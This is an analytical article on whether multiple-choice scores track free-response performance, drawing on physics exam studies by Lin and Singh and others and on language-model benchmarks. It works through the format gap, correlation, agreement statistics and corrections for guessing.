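# Do Multiple-Choice Scores Track Free-Response Performance? Evidence from Physics Exams and Language Models

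## Choosing an answer, producing an answer, and three ways the scores can agree

A multiple-choice question comes with a fixed list of options, one of which counts as correct. A free response is an answer the test taker produces without seeing any options, and it can range from a single number to a long explanation. Schools have used multiple-choice questions as a cheaper substitute for written answers for about a century. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do the same. On many standard tests, a model picks an answer from a list, although most people who use a model ask it to write one.

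Whether multiple-choice questions are a good enough substitute depends on how closely their scores follow free-response scores. Physics teachers have studied this on their own exams, and Lin and Singh (2016), in *Can Free-Response Questions Be Approximated by Multiple-Choice Equivalents?*, concluded that carefully designed multiple-choice questions can reflect students' relative performance on free-response versions of the same problems. Similar relative performance doesn't require similar scores, since two sets of scores can rank every test taker in the same order and still be thirty points apart. Scores can also be equal even though test takers answer different questions correctly in each format. The claim that multiple-choice scores "track" free-response scores could therefore mean that the scores are equal, that they rank test takers in the same order, or that test takers succeed on the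 same questions, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

### One question in two formats

In *Can Multiple-Choice Questions Simulate Free-Response Questions?*, Lin and Singh (2016) gave students in an introductory physics exam a friction problem that shows what the options add. An object weighing 20,000 N is at rest on a 25° slope. The coefficients of static and kinetic friction between the object and the slope are 0.90 and 0.80, respectively. Students must find the magnitude of the frictional force on the object, and the exam gives them sin 25° = 0.423 and cos 25° = 0.906.

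In the multiple-choice format, five options follow:

- (a) 8,460 N
- (b) 14,496 N
- (c) 16,308 N
- (d) 18,120 N
- (e) none of the above

In the free-response format, the problem leaves out the list of options and the student writes down a number. The text that both formats share is called the stem, and a wrong option is called a distractor. In paired questions, test takers see the same stem once with options and once without. This is the cleanest way to compare the formats because nothing else changes.

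The correct answer is (a). The object is not moving, so friction must balance the part of the weight that pulls it down the slope, 20,000 × 0.423 = 8,460 N. The distractors come from specific mistakes. Many students remember that friction equals a coefficient times the force pressing the object against the slope, and they calculate 0.90 × 18,120 = 16,308 N. That is the most friction the surface could supply before the object slipped, far more than it takes to hold the object still. Using the kinetic coefficient gives 14,496 N, and leaving out the coefficient gives 18,120 N.

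The answer options help students in two ways that the stem alone does not. A student who has no idea can guess and be right one time in five. A student who makes a slip and gets 9,000 N will see that it isn't an option, and may check the working before choosing (e).

### Why tests of language models use options

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models with one another and over time. Two well-known multiple-choice benchmarks are MMLU, which covers undergraduate-level subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By early 2026 the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU and over 80% on GPQA, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

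Multiple-choice questions are attractive mainly because grading them is cheap and objective. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army tried the format on a large scale in 1917, and it spread through schools once machines could grade the tests.

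The grading problem is, if anything, worse for language models. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading a free response as deciding whether it belongs to the question's set of correct answers. A program can check a numerical answer because the set is small. When the answer is a sentence, the set contains every acceptable wording of every acceptable answer, which is too many to list. Providing a list of options reduces the set to a single letter.

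It also changes the model's task from producing a correct answer to telling one apart from several incorrect ones. Chandak and colleagues show that this is easier than judging answers in general, in the sense that anyone who could reliably judge any single answer could solve every multiple-choice question by checking the options one at a time. The reverse does not hold, because a multiple-choice question guarantees that one option is right, while an answer presented alone may be wrong.

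Balepur and colleagues compared how often evaluators and users ask for this kind of selection. Multiple-choice tasks made up 32% of HELM, a broad evaluation suite, 71% of the tests in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 and 79% of the OpenLLM leaderboard. They estimated that only 7.2% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something, which is about as close as ordinary use comes to picking from a list. The imbalance is large, though these figures describe the suites and users of 2023 and 2024.

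Even with this imbalance, a choice test is a fair and inexpensive stand-in for a free-response test if models that pick good answers also write good ones. Balepur and colleagues doubt that they do, because earlier work found inconsistencies between the answers models approve and the answers they generate. Researchers can now settle much of this dispute by running both formats, since a second language model can compare a short free response with a reference answer (a method known as answer matching).

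A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits such systems with large gains in mathematics, coding and science. Reasoning models may use the options in a multiple-choice question differently from other models, because they have many chances to compare their intermediate work with the options before answering.

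### Equal scores, equal order, the same questions

Suppose three models answer the same questions in both formats. They score 90, 80 and 70% with options, and 70, 55 and 40% without. Either test is enough to identify the best model, since the order is the same. But using the weakest model's multiple-choice score to estimate how often it would be right without options would give a figure 30 percentage points too high.

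The difference in level, called the format gap, is multiple-choice accuracy minus free-response accuracy on paired questions, in percentage points. Here it is 20 points for the best model, 25 for the middle one and 30 for the weakest.

Researchers who compare two tests usually report a correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. For these three models, each free-response score equals 1.5 times the choice score minus 65, so r is exactly 1 even though no model has the same score on both tests.

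Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, warned medical researchers about this error. Points on any rising straight line have a correlation of 1, but two methods agree only if the points fall on the line where both readings are equal. Their example used two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Most readings lay between 350 and 650 litres a minute, and the two sets of readings correlated at 0.94. Yet the meters could differ by almost 80 litres a minute on the same person, which was too much for clinical use.

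Their remedy is to report the mean difference plus and minus two standard deviations. For the three models, the mean gap is 25 points and the standard deviation is 5, so the limits are 15 and 35 points. Three models are too few to estimate such limits, but the calculation shows how far apart the scores are, which the correlation does not.

Rank agreement, the third kind, is how far the two formats put the models in the same order. If the free-response scores were 70, 69 and 40, the order would stay the same but r would drop to 0.88. If three other models scored 90, 88 and 40 on multiple choice and 70, 72 and 20 on free response, the top two would change places even though r would be 0.998. A reader who saw only that correlation would probably conclude that the formats were interchangeable. Chandak and colleagues argue that order matters more than level for public leaderboards, because people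 use them to choose a model.

Totals and rankings both leave out which questions a model got right. Question-level agreement is how far the two formats mark the same test taker right on the same questions, and it matters to anyone who reads a benchmark as a map of what a model knows. Suppose one model answers 100 paired questions with these results:

| | Right without options | Wrong without options | Total |
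|---|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Wrong with options | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 20-point format gap is a net figure, since the model gained 25 questions when the options appeared and lost 5. The model gets the same verdict in both formats on 45 + 25 = 70 questions, but a good part of this 70% agreement would arise by chance. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a useless grader that marks everything "correct", which will agree with the truth 70% of the time if the model is right 70% of the time.

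Scott's pi, a statistic for comparing two sets of verdicts, corrects for this:

π = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.70. Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The average of the two success rates, 0.70 and 0.50, is 0.60, and the average of the two failure rates is 0.40. Two unrelated verdicts with these average rates would both be "right" 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the time and both be "wrong" 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of the time, so Pe = 0.52. Then π = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

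Part of the shortfall comes from the gap between the two formats' totals. With totals of 70 and 50, the formats can agree on at most 80 questions, which would give a π of only 0.58. A low π can therefore reflect a difference in totals, scatter across questions, or both, so the four counts in the table are more informative than π alone.

Cohen's kappa, a related statistic, calculates chance agreement from the two separate success rates and is 0.40 here. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because, for a given observed agreement, kappa rises as those rates move apart, so a test would score higher for misestimating the success rate.

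*ClinEdge* (2026), a small medical benchmark, found fairly similar totals in the two formats but many differences on individual cases. It tested seven models on six clinical cases in both formats, keeping the patient, image and clinical question the same. The models passed 8 of 42 multiple-choice attempts and 12 of 42 free-response attempts. The verdict changed with the format in 16 of the 42 pairs, with 10 passed only in free response and 6 only in multiple choice. Only 2 were passed in both. Scott's pi for these counts is about −0.05, so knowing that a model passed a case in one format would not have helped predict whether it passed in the other.

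The numbers are small, and 6 of the 10 changes in favour of free response come from a single case about the cervical spine, which one model passed with options and all seven passed without them. A model that answers the same question twice in the same format will sometimes change its answer, so the rate of changed verdicts between formats should be compared with that rate. *ClinEdge* instead treats a rate clearly above zero as proof that the format has a real effect.

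### How much of the gap is guessing

Some format gap is simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of questions that a test taker can answer outright, and suppose that on the rest the test taker guesses at random among k options. The expected multiple-choice score is then

p + (1 − p)/k

A model that can answer 40% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest should score 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 55% on a test with four options, 52% with five and 46% with ten. If p is the share of questions a model can answer and k is the number of options, guessing adds (1 − p)/k to the expected score, so it helps weak test takers more than strong ones. It does not change their expected order, because the expected score still rises with p. Luck can still change the order on a particular test. On 100 four-option questions, 60 blind guesses add 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, which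 is enough to reverse the order of two models that are a point or two apart.

With four options, the formula predicts multiple-choice scores of 77.5, 66.25 and 55% for the three invented models, but they scored 90, 80 and 70%. Guessing would account for 7.5 of the 20 points between the top model's free-response and multiple-choice scores, and 15 of the 30 points for the bottom model, so the options must also have helped in some other way.

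Teachers once tried to correct for guessing on multiple-choice tests by subtracting a fraction of the wrong answers from the right ones. The corrected score is R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number right, W is the number wrong, and k is the number of options per question. A student with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test gets a corrected score of 22. In *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, Frary (1988) explains why this score still does not estimate what the student would have scored on a fill-in-the-blank test.

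One reason is partial knowledge. A student who can rule out one distractor on each of 15 four-option questions, and guesses among the remaining three, will get about 5 right and 10 wrong. After the correction, the student still has 1⅔ points from questions to which they did not know the answer. People also recognise answers that they could not have produced, such as the right spelling of a word in a list. Frary concludes that no theory predicts how large these effects will be, so the relation between choice scores and performance outside the test has to be measured by experiment.

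Misconceptions have the opposite effect. A student who is sure that friction equals 0.90 times the pressing force picks 16,308 N every time rather than guessing among the five options, and so gains nothing from the list. For reasons like these, Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible".

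Answer options can also help a language model detect a mistake. Another physics question in the work of Chandak and colleagues asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's entropy change and answered 2.89 J/K. The multiple-choice version has ten options, and none of them is 2.89, so a model that makes the same mistake with the options in view has a sign that something is wrong.

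The guessing formula is still a useful baseline. A gap well above (1 − p)/k suggests the options supplied information. A gap below it suggests that the distractors misled test takers, or that something about the free-response version made it easier.

### Noise and spread in a correlation

Two features of a study can raise or lower a correlation even when the underlying relationship between the formats stays the same. One is reliability, the share of the variation in a test's scores that comes from real differences between test takers. The rest is noise from sources such as lucky guesses, a small and unrepresentative set of questions, or a model that gives a different answer when asked again.

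Two noisy tests of the same ability cannot correlate perfectly. *A standard for test reliability in group research* states the psychologist Charles Spearman's rule that the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 1 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation is √0.56, or about 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 between a multiple-choice test and a free-response test may therefore mean that both measure exactly the same ability.

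The correction can also be used to work back from an observed correlation to the true one. The clinical study *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* gives an example with the same two reliabilities, in which an observed correlation of 0.50 implies a true correlation of 0.67.

The rule holds when the errors in the two tests are independent, which may not be true of paired questions because they share stems. If the stems happen to cover topics that suit one model, its scores rise in both formats, and the observed correlation can be higher than the rule predicts. Bland and Altman advise taking each measurement twice, since poor repeatability in either method limits how well the two can agree. This is easy with language models, because researchers can rerun the same questions in the same format and count how many verdicts change.

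The correlation also depends on the spread of ability in the group. In Bland and Altman's data, the two meters correlated at 0.94 across everybody, but at 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those above. They point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree worse in each subgroup than they do overall.

Suppose both formats measure the same ability on the same scale, and each adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected correlation between the two scores is 20² / (20² + 5²) = 0.94. If the same tests, with the same noise, are given to models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the expected correlation falls to 5² / (5² + 5²) = 0.50.

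Almost any two sensible tests will therefore correlate highly when the models compared range from small ones that fit on a laptop to the largest commercial systems. But a person choosing a model is more often comparing three or four near the top whose scores are a few points apart, and a correlation across the full range of models is poor evidence of how those few rank.

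## The two-question physics experiment of Lin and Singh

Lin and Singh first presented their experiment at a physics education conference in Omaha in August 2011 and published a fuller account in the *American Journal of Physics* in August 2013. The copies dated 2016 are online postings of the same two papers. The experiment used only two questions, which appeared on final exams in introductory physics. In one course, 153 students answered both as free-response questions. In a similar course, 185 students answered the same questions with five options each.

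No student answered in both formats, so comparing the formats also means comparing two classes. To check that the classes were alike, Lin and Singh used the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question multiple-choice test of basic mechanics. The free-response class averaged 15.10 at the start of the semester and 19.85 at the end, while the multiple-choice class averaged 16.32 and 20.98. Lin and Singh call the classes comparable because neither difference is statistically significant, but the p-values, 0.071 and 0.082, are close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. The multiple-choice class may well have been slightly stronger.

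### Where the wrong options came from

The most tempting wrong option in the friction question, 16,308 N, rests on the assumption that static friction is always at its maximum.

Earlier work had shown that this assumption is common. In *Effect of Misconception on Transfer in Problem Solving*, first published in 2007, Singh (2016) gave 115 students a nearly identical multiple-choice question about a 15,000 N car parked on a 30° slope. Only 16% chose the right answer, 7,500 N. About 40% chose the maximum static friction, and about 20% used the coefficient of kinetic friction, which applies to sliding objects.

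The mistake is also hard to correct. Another 272 students first solved a version in which the slope is frictionless and a cable holds the car. The cable has to pull with the same 7,500 N, since the weight and the push of the slope are unchanged. On the cable question, 61% were right, but only 17% were right on the friction question that followed. Another 45 students also had to choose the correct force diagram for each situation, and 14% of them got the friction question right. In interviews, students often told Singh that friction has a special formula. A mistake this stable makes a good distractor, because students will probably make it whether or not it appears among the answer choices.

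The other two numerical distractors came from mistakes students made in a pilot study for the new experiment. Some students confused static with kinetic friction, and some split the weight into components incorrectly.

The other question is about a roller-coaster cart going over a hump on a frictionless track. Students must find the normal force, which is the push of the track on the cart. They first need the cart's speed v, and conservation of energy gives v² = 2gh, where h is the height the cart has dropped and g is the strength of gravity. On the hump the cart follows a curve of radius r, so it accelerates towards the centre of the curve, which is downwards, at v²/r. For a cart of mass m, the weight mg must therefore exceed the upward push of the track by mv²/r:

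normal force = mg − mv²/r

The push is smaller than the cart's weight, which is why riders feel light at the top of a hump.

Many students get the sign wrong. Singh (2016), in *Centripetal Acceleration* (first published in 2009), traces this to the term "centripetal force", which students mistake for a separate force of nature. They add it to the weight, assume that all the forces balance, and get mg + mv²/r. That answer implies that riders feel heavier going over the hump, and Singh suggests that students who imagined the ride might have caught the error.

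Lin and Singh made this answer one of the options. They took two other options from their pilot study, in which some students wrote mg, ignoring the acceleration, and others wrote mv²/r, leaving out gravity. The last distractor uses the right formula with the wrong speed, which some students get by adding the two heights given in the problem.

### Three scores for every free answer

Lin and Singh graded the free responses with a rubric that set the credit for each approach and the deduction for each mistake. On the friction question, a student who balanced the forces could earn the full 1 point. A student who used the maximum static friction could earn at most 0.5, one who used kinetic friction at most 0.3, and one who wrote down both without choosing at most 0.4. On the roller-coaster question, finding the speed by conservation of energy was worth 0.3, and applying Newton's second law with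 the right acceleration was worth 0.7. They deducted 0.2 for a wrong sign, 0.3 for leaving out gravity, and 0.5 for treating the acceleration as zero.

They then sorted the same free-response answers into the options of the multiple-choice version. They matched 84% of the friction answers and 88% of the roller-coaster answers to a listed option. These figures include correct answers, which would match in any well-made question. For wrong answers alone, the rates calculated from the published percentages are about 78% for friction and 86% for the roller coaster. These rates are still high for options written before these students took the exam.

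Lin and Singh used the sorted answers to calculate two simulated multiple-choice scores. Right/wrong scoring gave 1 for the correct option and 0 for everything else. Weighted scoring gave each wrong option partial credit for the understanding it shows, with the amounts taken from the rubric. For example, the wrong sign on the roller-coaster question loses 0.2 points in the rubric, so the option with that error is worth 0.8.

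The journal version gives the credit for each option and the percentage of each class that gave or chose it. For the friction question:

| Answer | Credit | Free-response class | Multiple-choice class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,460 N (correct) | 1.0 | 28% | 34% |
| 14,496 N (kinetic friction) | 0.3 | 7% | 7% |
| 16,308 N (maximum static friction) | 0.5 | 46% | 42% |
| 18,120 N (no coefficient) | 0.2 or 0.9 | 3% | 6% |
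| None of the above | 0 | 16% | 10% |

For the roller-coaster question:

| Answer | Credit | Free-response class | Multiple-choice class |
|---|---|---|---|
| mg | 0.2 | 9% | 29% |
| mg + mv²/r | 0.8 | 31% | 25% |
| mv²/r | 0.7 | 28% | 15% |
| mg − mv²/r, speed from both heights | 0.9 | 6% | 3% |
| mg − mv²/r (correct) | 1.0 | 14% | 28% |
| Other | none listed | 12% | 1% |

The students saw numbers instead of these formulas. The credit for 18,120 N is 0.2 in the conference paper and 0.9 in the journal paper.

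Every free answer now had three scores, and Lin and Singh correlated the rubric score with each simulated score. Right/wrong scoring correlated with the rubric at 0.890 on the friction question but only 0.483 on the roller-coaster question. Weighted scoring correlated at 0.925 on the friction question and 0.945 on the roller-coaster question. In the conference paper, Lin and Singh had given the answer 18,120 N less credit and reported 0.928 for friction. They concluded from these results that teachers should give different wrong options different amounts of credit.

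### Where 0.89 and 0.48 come from

The published percentages are enough to work out most of this result. Multiplying each percentage in the free-response class by the credit for that answer gives the average weighted score. For friction, with the conference paper's 0.2 for 18,120 N, it is

0.28 × 1.0 + 0.07 × 0.3 + 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0 = 0.537

or about 54%. The journal's 0.9 raises it to 56%. For the roller coaster, with no credit for unmatched answers, it is

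0.09 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 1.0 = 0.656

or about 66%.

Right/wrong scoring makes the roller-coaster question look much harder than the other, with 14% correct compared with 28%. Weighted scoring makes it look easier, although the students and their answers are the same, because it changes the credit given for wrong answers.

That value is a matter of judgement. A student who invents a centripetal force gets 0.8, while a student who misuses the formula for static friction gets 0.5. Both have misunderstood the main concept their question tests, and another teacher might reasonably treat the two mistakes as equally bad. If the answers mg + mv²/r and mv²/r also earned 0.5, the roller-coaster average would fall to 51% and the friction question would again be the easier one.

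The same percentages also predict how closely right/wrong scores follow weighted scores. Let p be the share of students with the correct answer, m the average weighted score and s² the variance of the weighted scores (the average squared credit minus m²). A correct answer earns 1 under both scorings and a wrong answer earns 0 under one of them, so the correlation simplifies to

r = p(1 − m) / √(p(1 − p) × s²)

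For the friction question, p = 0.28, m = 0.537 and s² = 0.1141, so r = 0.1296 / √(0.2016 × 0.1141) = 0.85. For the roller-coaster question, p = 0.14, m = 0.656 and s² = 0.0975, so r = 0.0482 / √(0.1204 × 0.0975) = 0.44. With the journal's credit for 18,120 N, r for the friction question becomes 0.82.

Lin and Singh reported correlations of 0.890 and 0.483. Values calculated from two columns of a table, without individual student records, come close to both and reproduce the large drop between them. An exact match would be surprising because Lin and Singh used the full rubric, which separates answers more finely than the option credits do.

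The drop comes from the partial credit given to wrong answers. On the friction question, wrong answers earned 0.36 on average, far below the 1 point for a correct answer, so most of the variation in weighted scores is between right and wrong answers. Right/wrong scoring accounts for about 73% of the variation (the square of the correlation). On the roller-coaster question, wrong answers earned 0.60 on average and ranged from 0 to 0.9. Most of the variation there is among students who answered incorrectly, so right/wrong scoring accounts for only about 20% of the total.

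Lin and Singh attribute the difference to the number of good distractors. The friction question has one very strong distractor, while the roller-coaster question has several, each reflecting a different level of understanding. This is part of the explanation, but the generosity of the partial credit matters at least as much. Halving the published credit for every wrong option on the roller-coaster question would raise the predicted correlation from 0.44 to 0.87, without changing the students' answers or the ranking of the distractors. A teacher with a stricter rubric could have run the same exam and concluded that right/wrong scoring works well for both questions.

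Researchers can rank wrong options without relying on their own judgement. In *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory*, Smith, Louis and colleagues (2019) did this using answers from more than 7,000 students to another mechanics test. They assumed that students who get most questions right also choose better wrong answers. Their method ranks a question's wrong options, but its values have no meaning outside that question. It therefore can't show whether the best wrong option should score 0.8 or 0.4, and the roller-coaster correlation depends heavily on that score.

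### What the correlations compare

Lin and Singh scored 153 students' written answers with a rubric, scored them again after sorting them into multiple-choice options, and compared the two sets of scores. The correlation of 0.945 therefore measures how closely two scorings of the same answers agree. These students never saw the options, and the experiment has no data on whether students who do well on the free-response question also do well on the multiple-choice question.

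Lin and Singh (2011) state this more plainly in a poster abstract on the same study, *Correlation Between Students' Performance on Free-response and Multiple-choice Questions*, where they write that the free responses were "graded twice". They infer from the match that carefully designed multiple-choice tests can mirror relative performance on free-response questions. This inference assumes that a student who writes 16,308 N on a blank page would also choose 16,308 N from a list.

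This is probably true of students with a firm misconception about friction, but it is less likely for students whose answer isn't listed. On the roller-coaster question, which has no "none of the above" option, 12% of the free-response class gave an answer that matched none of the options. If those students had seen the options, they would have had to look for their mistake, guess, or choose the number that seemed closest. The simulation can't show which they would have done, because it scores the answers they wrote without seeing the options.

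The correlations measure how much of the rubric's information remains when a grader knows only which option an answer falls under. With weighted scoring, the options account for about 86% of the variation in rubric scores on the friction question and about 89% on the roller-coaster question. This is useful to exam writers because it means that five well-chosen categories lose little of what a trained grader would have noticed. However, these figures are close to a best case for how well the two formats would agree for real students, because the simulation leaves out lucky guesses, hints from the options and second thoughts, which would all add differences between the formats.

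The two scores also lack the independent noise that normally weakens a correlation between two tests, because both come from the same answer. If a student misread the roller-coaster diagram or ran out of time, the resulting bad answer affects both scores.

Some of the journal paper's claims go further than this evidence allows. Lin and Singh write that multiple-choice questions can be as accurate for assessment as free-response questions graded with a rubric, once research has set the weights. Supporting that claim would require having the same students answer in both formats, or at least a comparison of two classes that showed very similar results.

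### The class that saw the options

The 185 students in the multiple-choice class are the only ones we can observe choosing from a list. Their answers to the friction question closely resembled those of the free-response class. The most common answer in both classes was the maximum static friction, at 42% and 46%, and no option's share differed by more than 6 points. The multiple-choice class scored 34% and the free-response class 28%, a 6-point gap, which is about what chance alone often produces between classes this large. If every student who couldn't solve the problem had guessed blindly, the multiple-choice score would have been 42%. The actual score of 34% is consistent with many students being confidently wrong.

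The classes differed much more on the roller-coaster question. In the multiple-choice class 28% of students answered correctly, against 14% in the free-response class, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The answer mg was the most common one in the multiple-choice class, at 29%, but only the fifth most common in the free-response class, at 9%. The two mistakes that dominated the free responses, mg + mv²/r and mv²/r, were both less common in the multiple-choice class. For the two sets of percentages to match, about a third of the students in one class would have to change their answers, compared with about a tenth on the friction question. Lin and Singh say that good multiple-choice questions can reasonably reflect the distribution of students' difficulties, which their friction data support but their roller-coaster data mostly don't.

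Guessing explains little of the 14-point gap, even though the observed score of 28% is close to the 31% (0.14 + 0.86/5) expected if every student who couldn't solve the roller-coaster problem had guessed blindly. Blind guesses would fall equally on all five options, and only 3% of the class chose the answer with the wrong speed, so at most about 15% of the class can have been guessing at random. They would have added about 3 points to the score. This estimate is rough, since that 3% is only five or six people.

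The rest of the gap could have come from the answer options. A student who sees a smaller number than expected in the list may rethink the sign, and one who is stuck may fall back on mg because it takes a single multiplication. The gap could also have come from differences between the classes, such as one instructor spending more time on circular motion. With only one class per format, the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The friction question suggests how much classes can vary, since 34% of the multiple-choice class solved it, compared with 16% of Singh's earlier students on a nearly identical question in the same format.

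Weighted scoring hides the difference between the classes on the roller-coaster question. Both average about 66%, because the extra correct answers, worth 1.0, balance the extra mg answers, worth 0.2. On the friction question, the journal's credits give averages of about 56% for the free-response class and 63% for the multiple-choice class.

Lin and Singh's main evidence from the class that saw options is a comparison of trends. They divided each class into five groups by overall final exam performance and plotted each group's average score on the two questions. In both classes, the stronger groups typically scored higher. The two classes' averages were also closer when both questions carried partial credit. Lin and Singh attribute this to the similarity between the weights and the rubric. They are surely right, because scoring that gives no credit for a wrong answer can't match the level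 of scoring that gives up to 0.9.

The trend is evidence that multiple-choice and free-response scores rank students similarly, because it comes from students who actually chose from a list. But such a trend is fairly easy to get, since almost any sensible physics question will separate the top fifth of a class from the bottom fifth. The two questions were also part of the exam that sorted the students, so some of the rise across groups is built in. Group averages can also hide changes in how individuals rank. If the options had helped one student and misled another in the same group, the two would have changed places while the average barely moved.

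### How far two questions reach

Some later accounts make the experiment sound more conclusive than it was. Wilcox and Pollock (2014), in *Coupled Multiple-response vs. Free-response Conceptual Assessment*, describe it as a study of two questions from the Force Concept Inventory whose average scores did not differ significantly between formats. In the journal paper, Lin and Singh use the Force Concept Inventory only to check the two classes, and the exam questions require numerical calculation. On the roller coaster question, the average scores were close when partial credit was given, but the share of correct answers was twice as high in one format as in the other.

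In July 2013 the paper set off an argument on Phys-L, a mailing list for physics teachers. John Denker called it a "travesty of science" in a message that Ze'ev quoted in full in a reply, *Multiple guess, OK?*. Denker complained that two hand-picked examples show only what he said everybody knew, that some free-response questions have good multiple-choice versions, while the conclusion reads as if it covered all questions. Clement, in *Multiple guess, OK?*, answered that the paper only "suggests" its conclusion and limits it to research-based questions with suitable scoring. He added that teachers often grade free responses badly, so a well-researched multiple-choice question may be the better test in practice.

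Clement is right about the wording of the main conclusion, and Denker is right that two questions can't show how often that conclusion holds. Even these two questions, written by the same researchers with the same method, gave different results. Lin and Singh also call for more research-based questions on other topics.

Lin and Singh also warn that the good correlations might disappear if the multiple-choice and free-response versions of a question differed more. Their two versions were unusually similar, since only the list of options differed, and earlier physics research had found that students may answer differently when the same idea appears in another context or form.

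Lin and Singh also warn that different mistakes can lead to the same option. On the roller-coaster question, some students found the speed with the equations for motion in a straight line, which don't apply to a curved track. They still got the correct answer because, on a frictionless track, these equations happen to give the same number as conservation of energy. The rubric deducts 0.2 for this mistake, but it can't be identified from a multiple-choice score.

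Students can reach the friction option of 18,120 N in two ways. One student may understand that the forces must balance but write cosine instead of sine, which loses only 0.1 under the rubric. Another may believe that friction simply equals the normal force, which earns at most 0.2. Because both students give the same answer, the option could be worth 0.2 in one version of the paper and 0.9 in the other. The change hardly affected the correlations, because only 3% of the free-response class gave that answer, but on a popular distractor it would have changed the results considerably. Lin and Singh propose a companion question that also asks for the normal force, so that a grader could tell the two students apart.

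Lin and Singh recommend research-based multiple-choice questions to instructors who care mostly about the average performance of a class and have many exams to grade. They consider free response more suitable for instructors who want to follow one student's complete solution or check long mathematical work, and they do not recommend replacing written exams with multiple-choice ones.

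## When the two formats agree for human test takers

Lin and Singh's experiment could not show whether students who do well in one format also do well in the other. Scott, Stelzer and Gladding (2006) provide some evidence on this in *Evaluating Multiple-choice Exams in Large Introductory Physics Courses*. They ranked a group of University of Illinois students separately by their multiple-choice exam scores, by physics instructors' grades for their written explanations, and by oral interviews. According to Wilcox and Pollock, the students thought aloud in the interviews while working on the same problems as in the exam. The multiple-choice ranking correlated at 0.94 with the interview ranking and at more than 0.94 with the explanation ranking.

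These correlations are very high, but they probably come from a small group. The margin of error on the interview figure runs from 0.85 to 1.00, and by the usual approximation, that lower limit suggests only about 20 students. A wide range of ability among them would also raise the correlations. Students explaining an exam answer have usually seen the options, so their explanations are not true free responses.

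On the Illinois exams, a student's total score for the semester was uncertain by only about 3%, less than a third of a letter grade. That total combined many questions, and older physics studies suggest that this makes the two formats agree much more closely. According to Wilcox and Pollock, Hudson and Hudson (1981) found a high correlation between multiple-choice tests and surprise free-response tests, particularly when they added up all the semester's multiple-choice tests. Kruglak (1965), who tested students on physics terminology, found a weaker correlation, averaging 0.59 according to *A comparison of integrated testlet and constructed-response question formats* (Slepkov and Shiell, 2014).

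Wilcox and Pollock treat these two results as a disagreement, but the number of questions could account for much of it. A test k times as long as one with reliability ρ has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a lengthened test. Suppose a multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.6, a free-response test has 0.7, and both measure exactly the same ability. The expected correlation between them is √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.65. Combining four such multiple-choice tests raises the reliability to (4 × 0.6)/(1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86 and the expected correlation to 0.77, although the questions are no better. Because the free-response test is also noisy, even an endlessly long multiple-choice test would correlate with it at only √0.7 ≈ 0.84.

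### One class, two versions of each exam

Slepkov and Shiell came closer to a proper paired experiment in an introductory course at Trent University in Canada. They took eight free-response physics problems and wrote four linked multiple-choice questions for each. In one problem, a piece of ice slides off a roof. In the free-response version, students work out how fast the ice leaves the roof, what path it follows and how far from the building it lands. In the multiple-choice version, they pick the right graph of the ice's speed, the right force diagram, the time it takes to slide and the landing distance.

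Students answered the multiple-choice questions on scratch cards. A star under the coating marked the correct option, so students knew each answer before they went on to a question that depended on it. They earned full credit for finding the star on the first try, half on the second and a tenth on the third. Each exam came in two versions that swapped the formats, so half the class wrote out a solution to a given problem while the other half answered it as multiple choice. The midterm had 155 students and the final had 131.

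All eight problems were easier with options, with averages of 56% in multiple choice and 39% in free response, a format gap of 17 points. Scratching answers at random earns 32% under this scoring, so if students who didn't know the answer had guessed at random, the multiple-choice average would have been 0.39 + 0.32 × 0.61 = 0.585, or about 59%. The actual average was slightly lower. Slepkov and Shiell infer that some distractors attracted students who would have done better by guessing at random.

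The gap ranged from 8 to 37 points across the eight problems. The problem with the largest gap was the hardest in free-response format, at 23%, but the fourth easiest in multiple-choice format, at 60%. An instructor who used the multiple-choice scores to decide what to reteach would have passed over the problem that students were least able to solve on their own.

The final exam repeated two midterm problems with new numbers, after students had been warned that at least one would reappear. On the midterm, multiple-choice scores on these problems were 13 and 14 points higher than free-response scores. On the final, the gaps were 0 and 2 points, because free-response scores had risen much more than multiple-choice scores. Students who have practised a problem apparently gain little from seeing the options. The same class can therefore show a large gap or none, depending on how well it knows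 the material.

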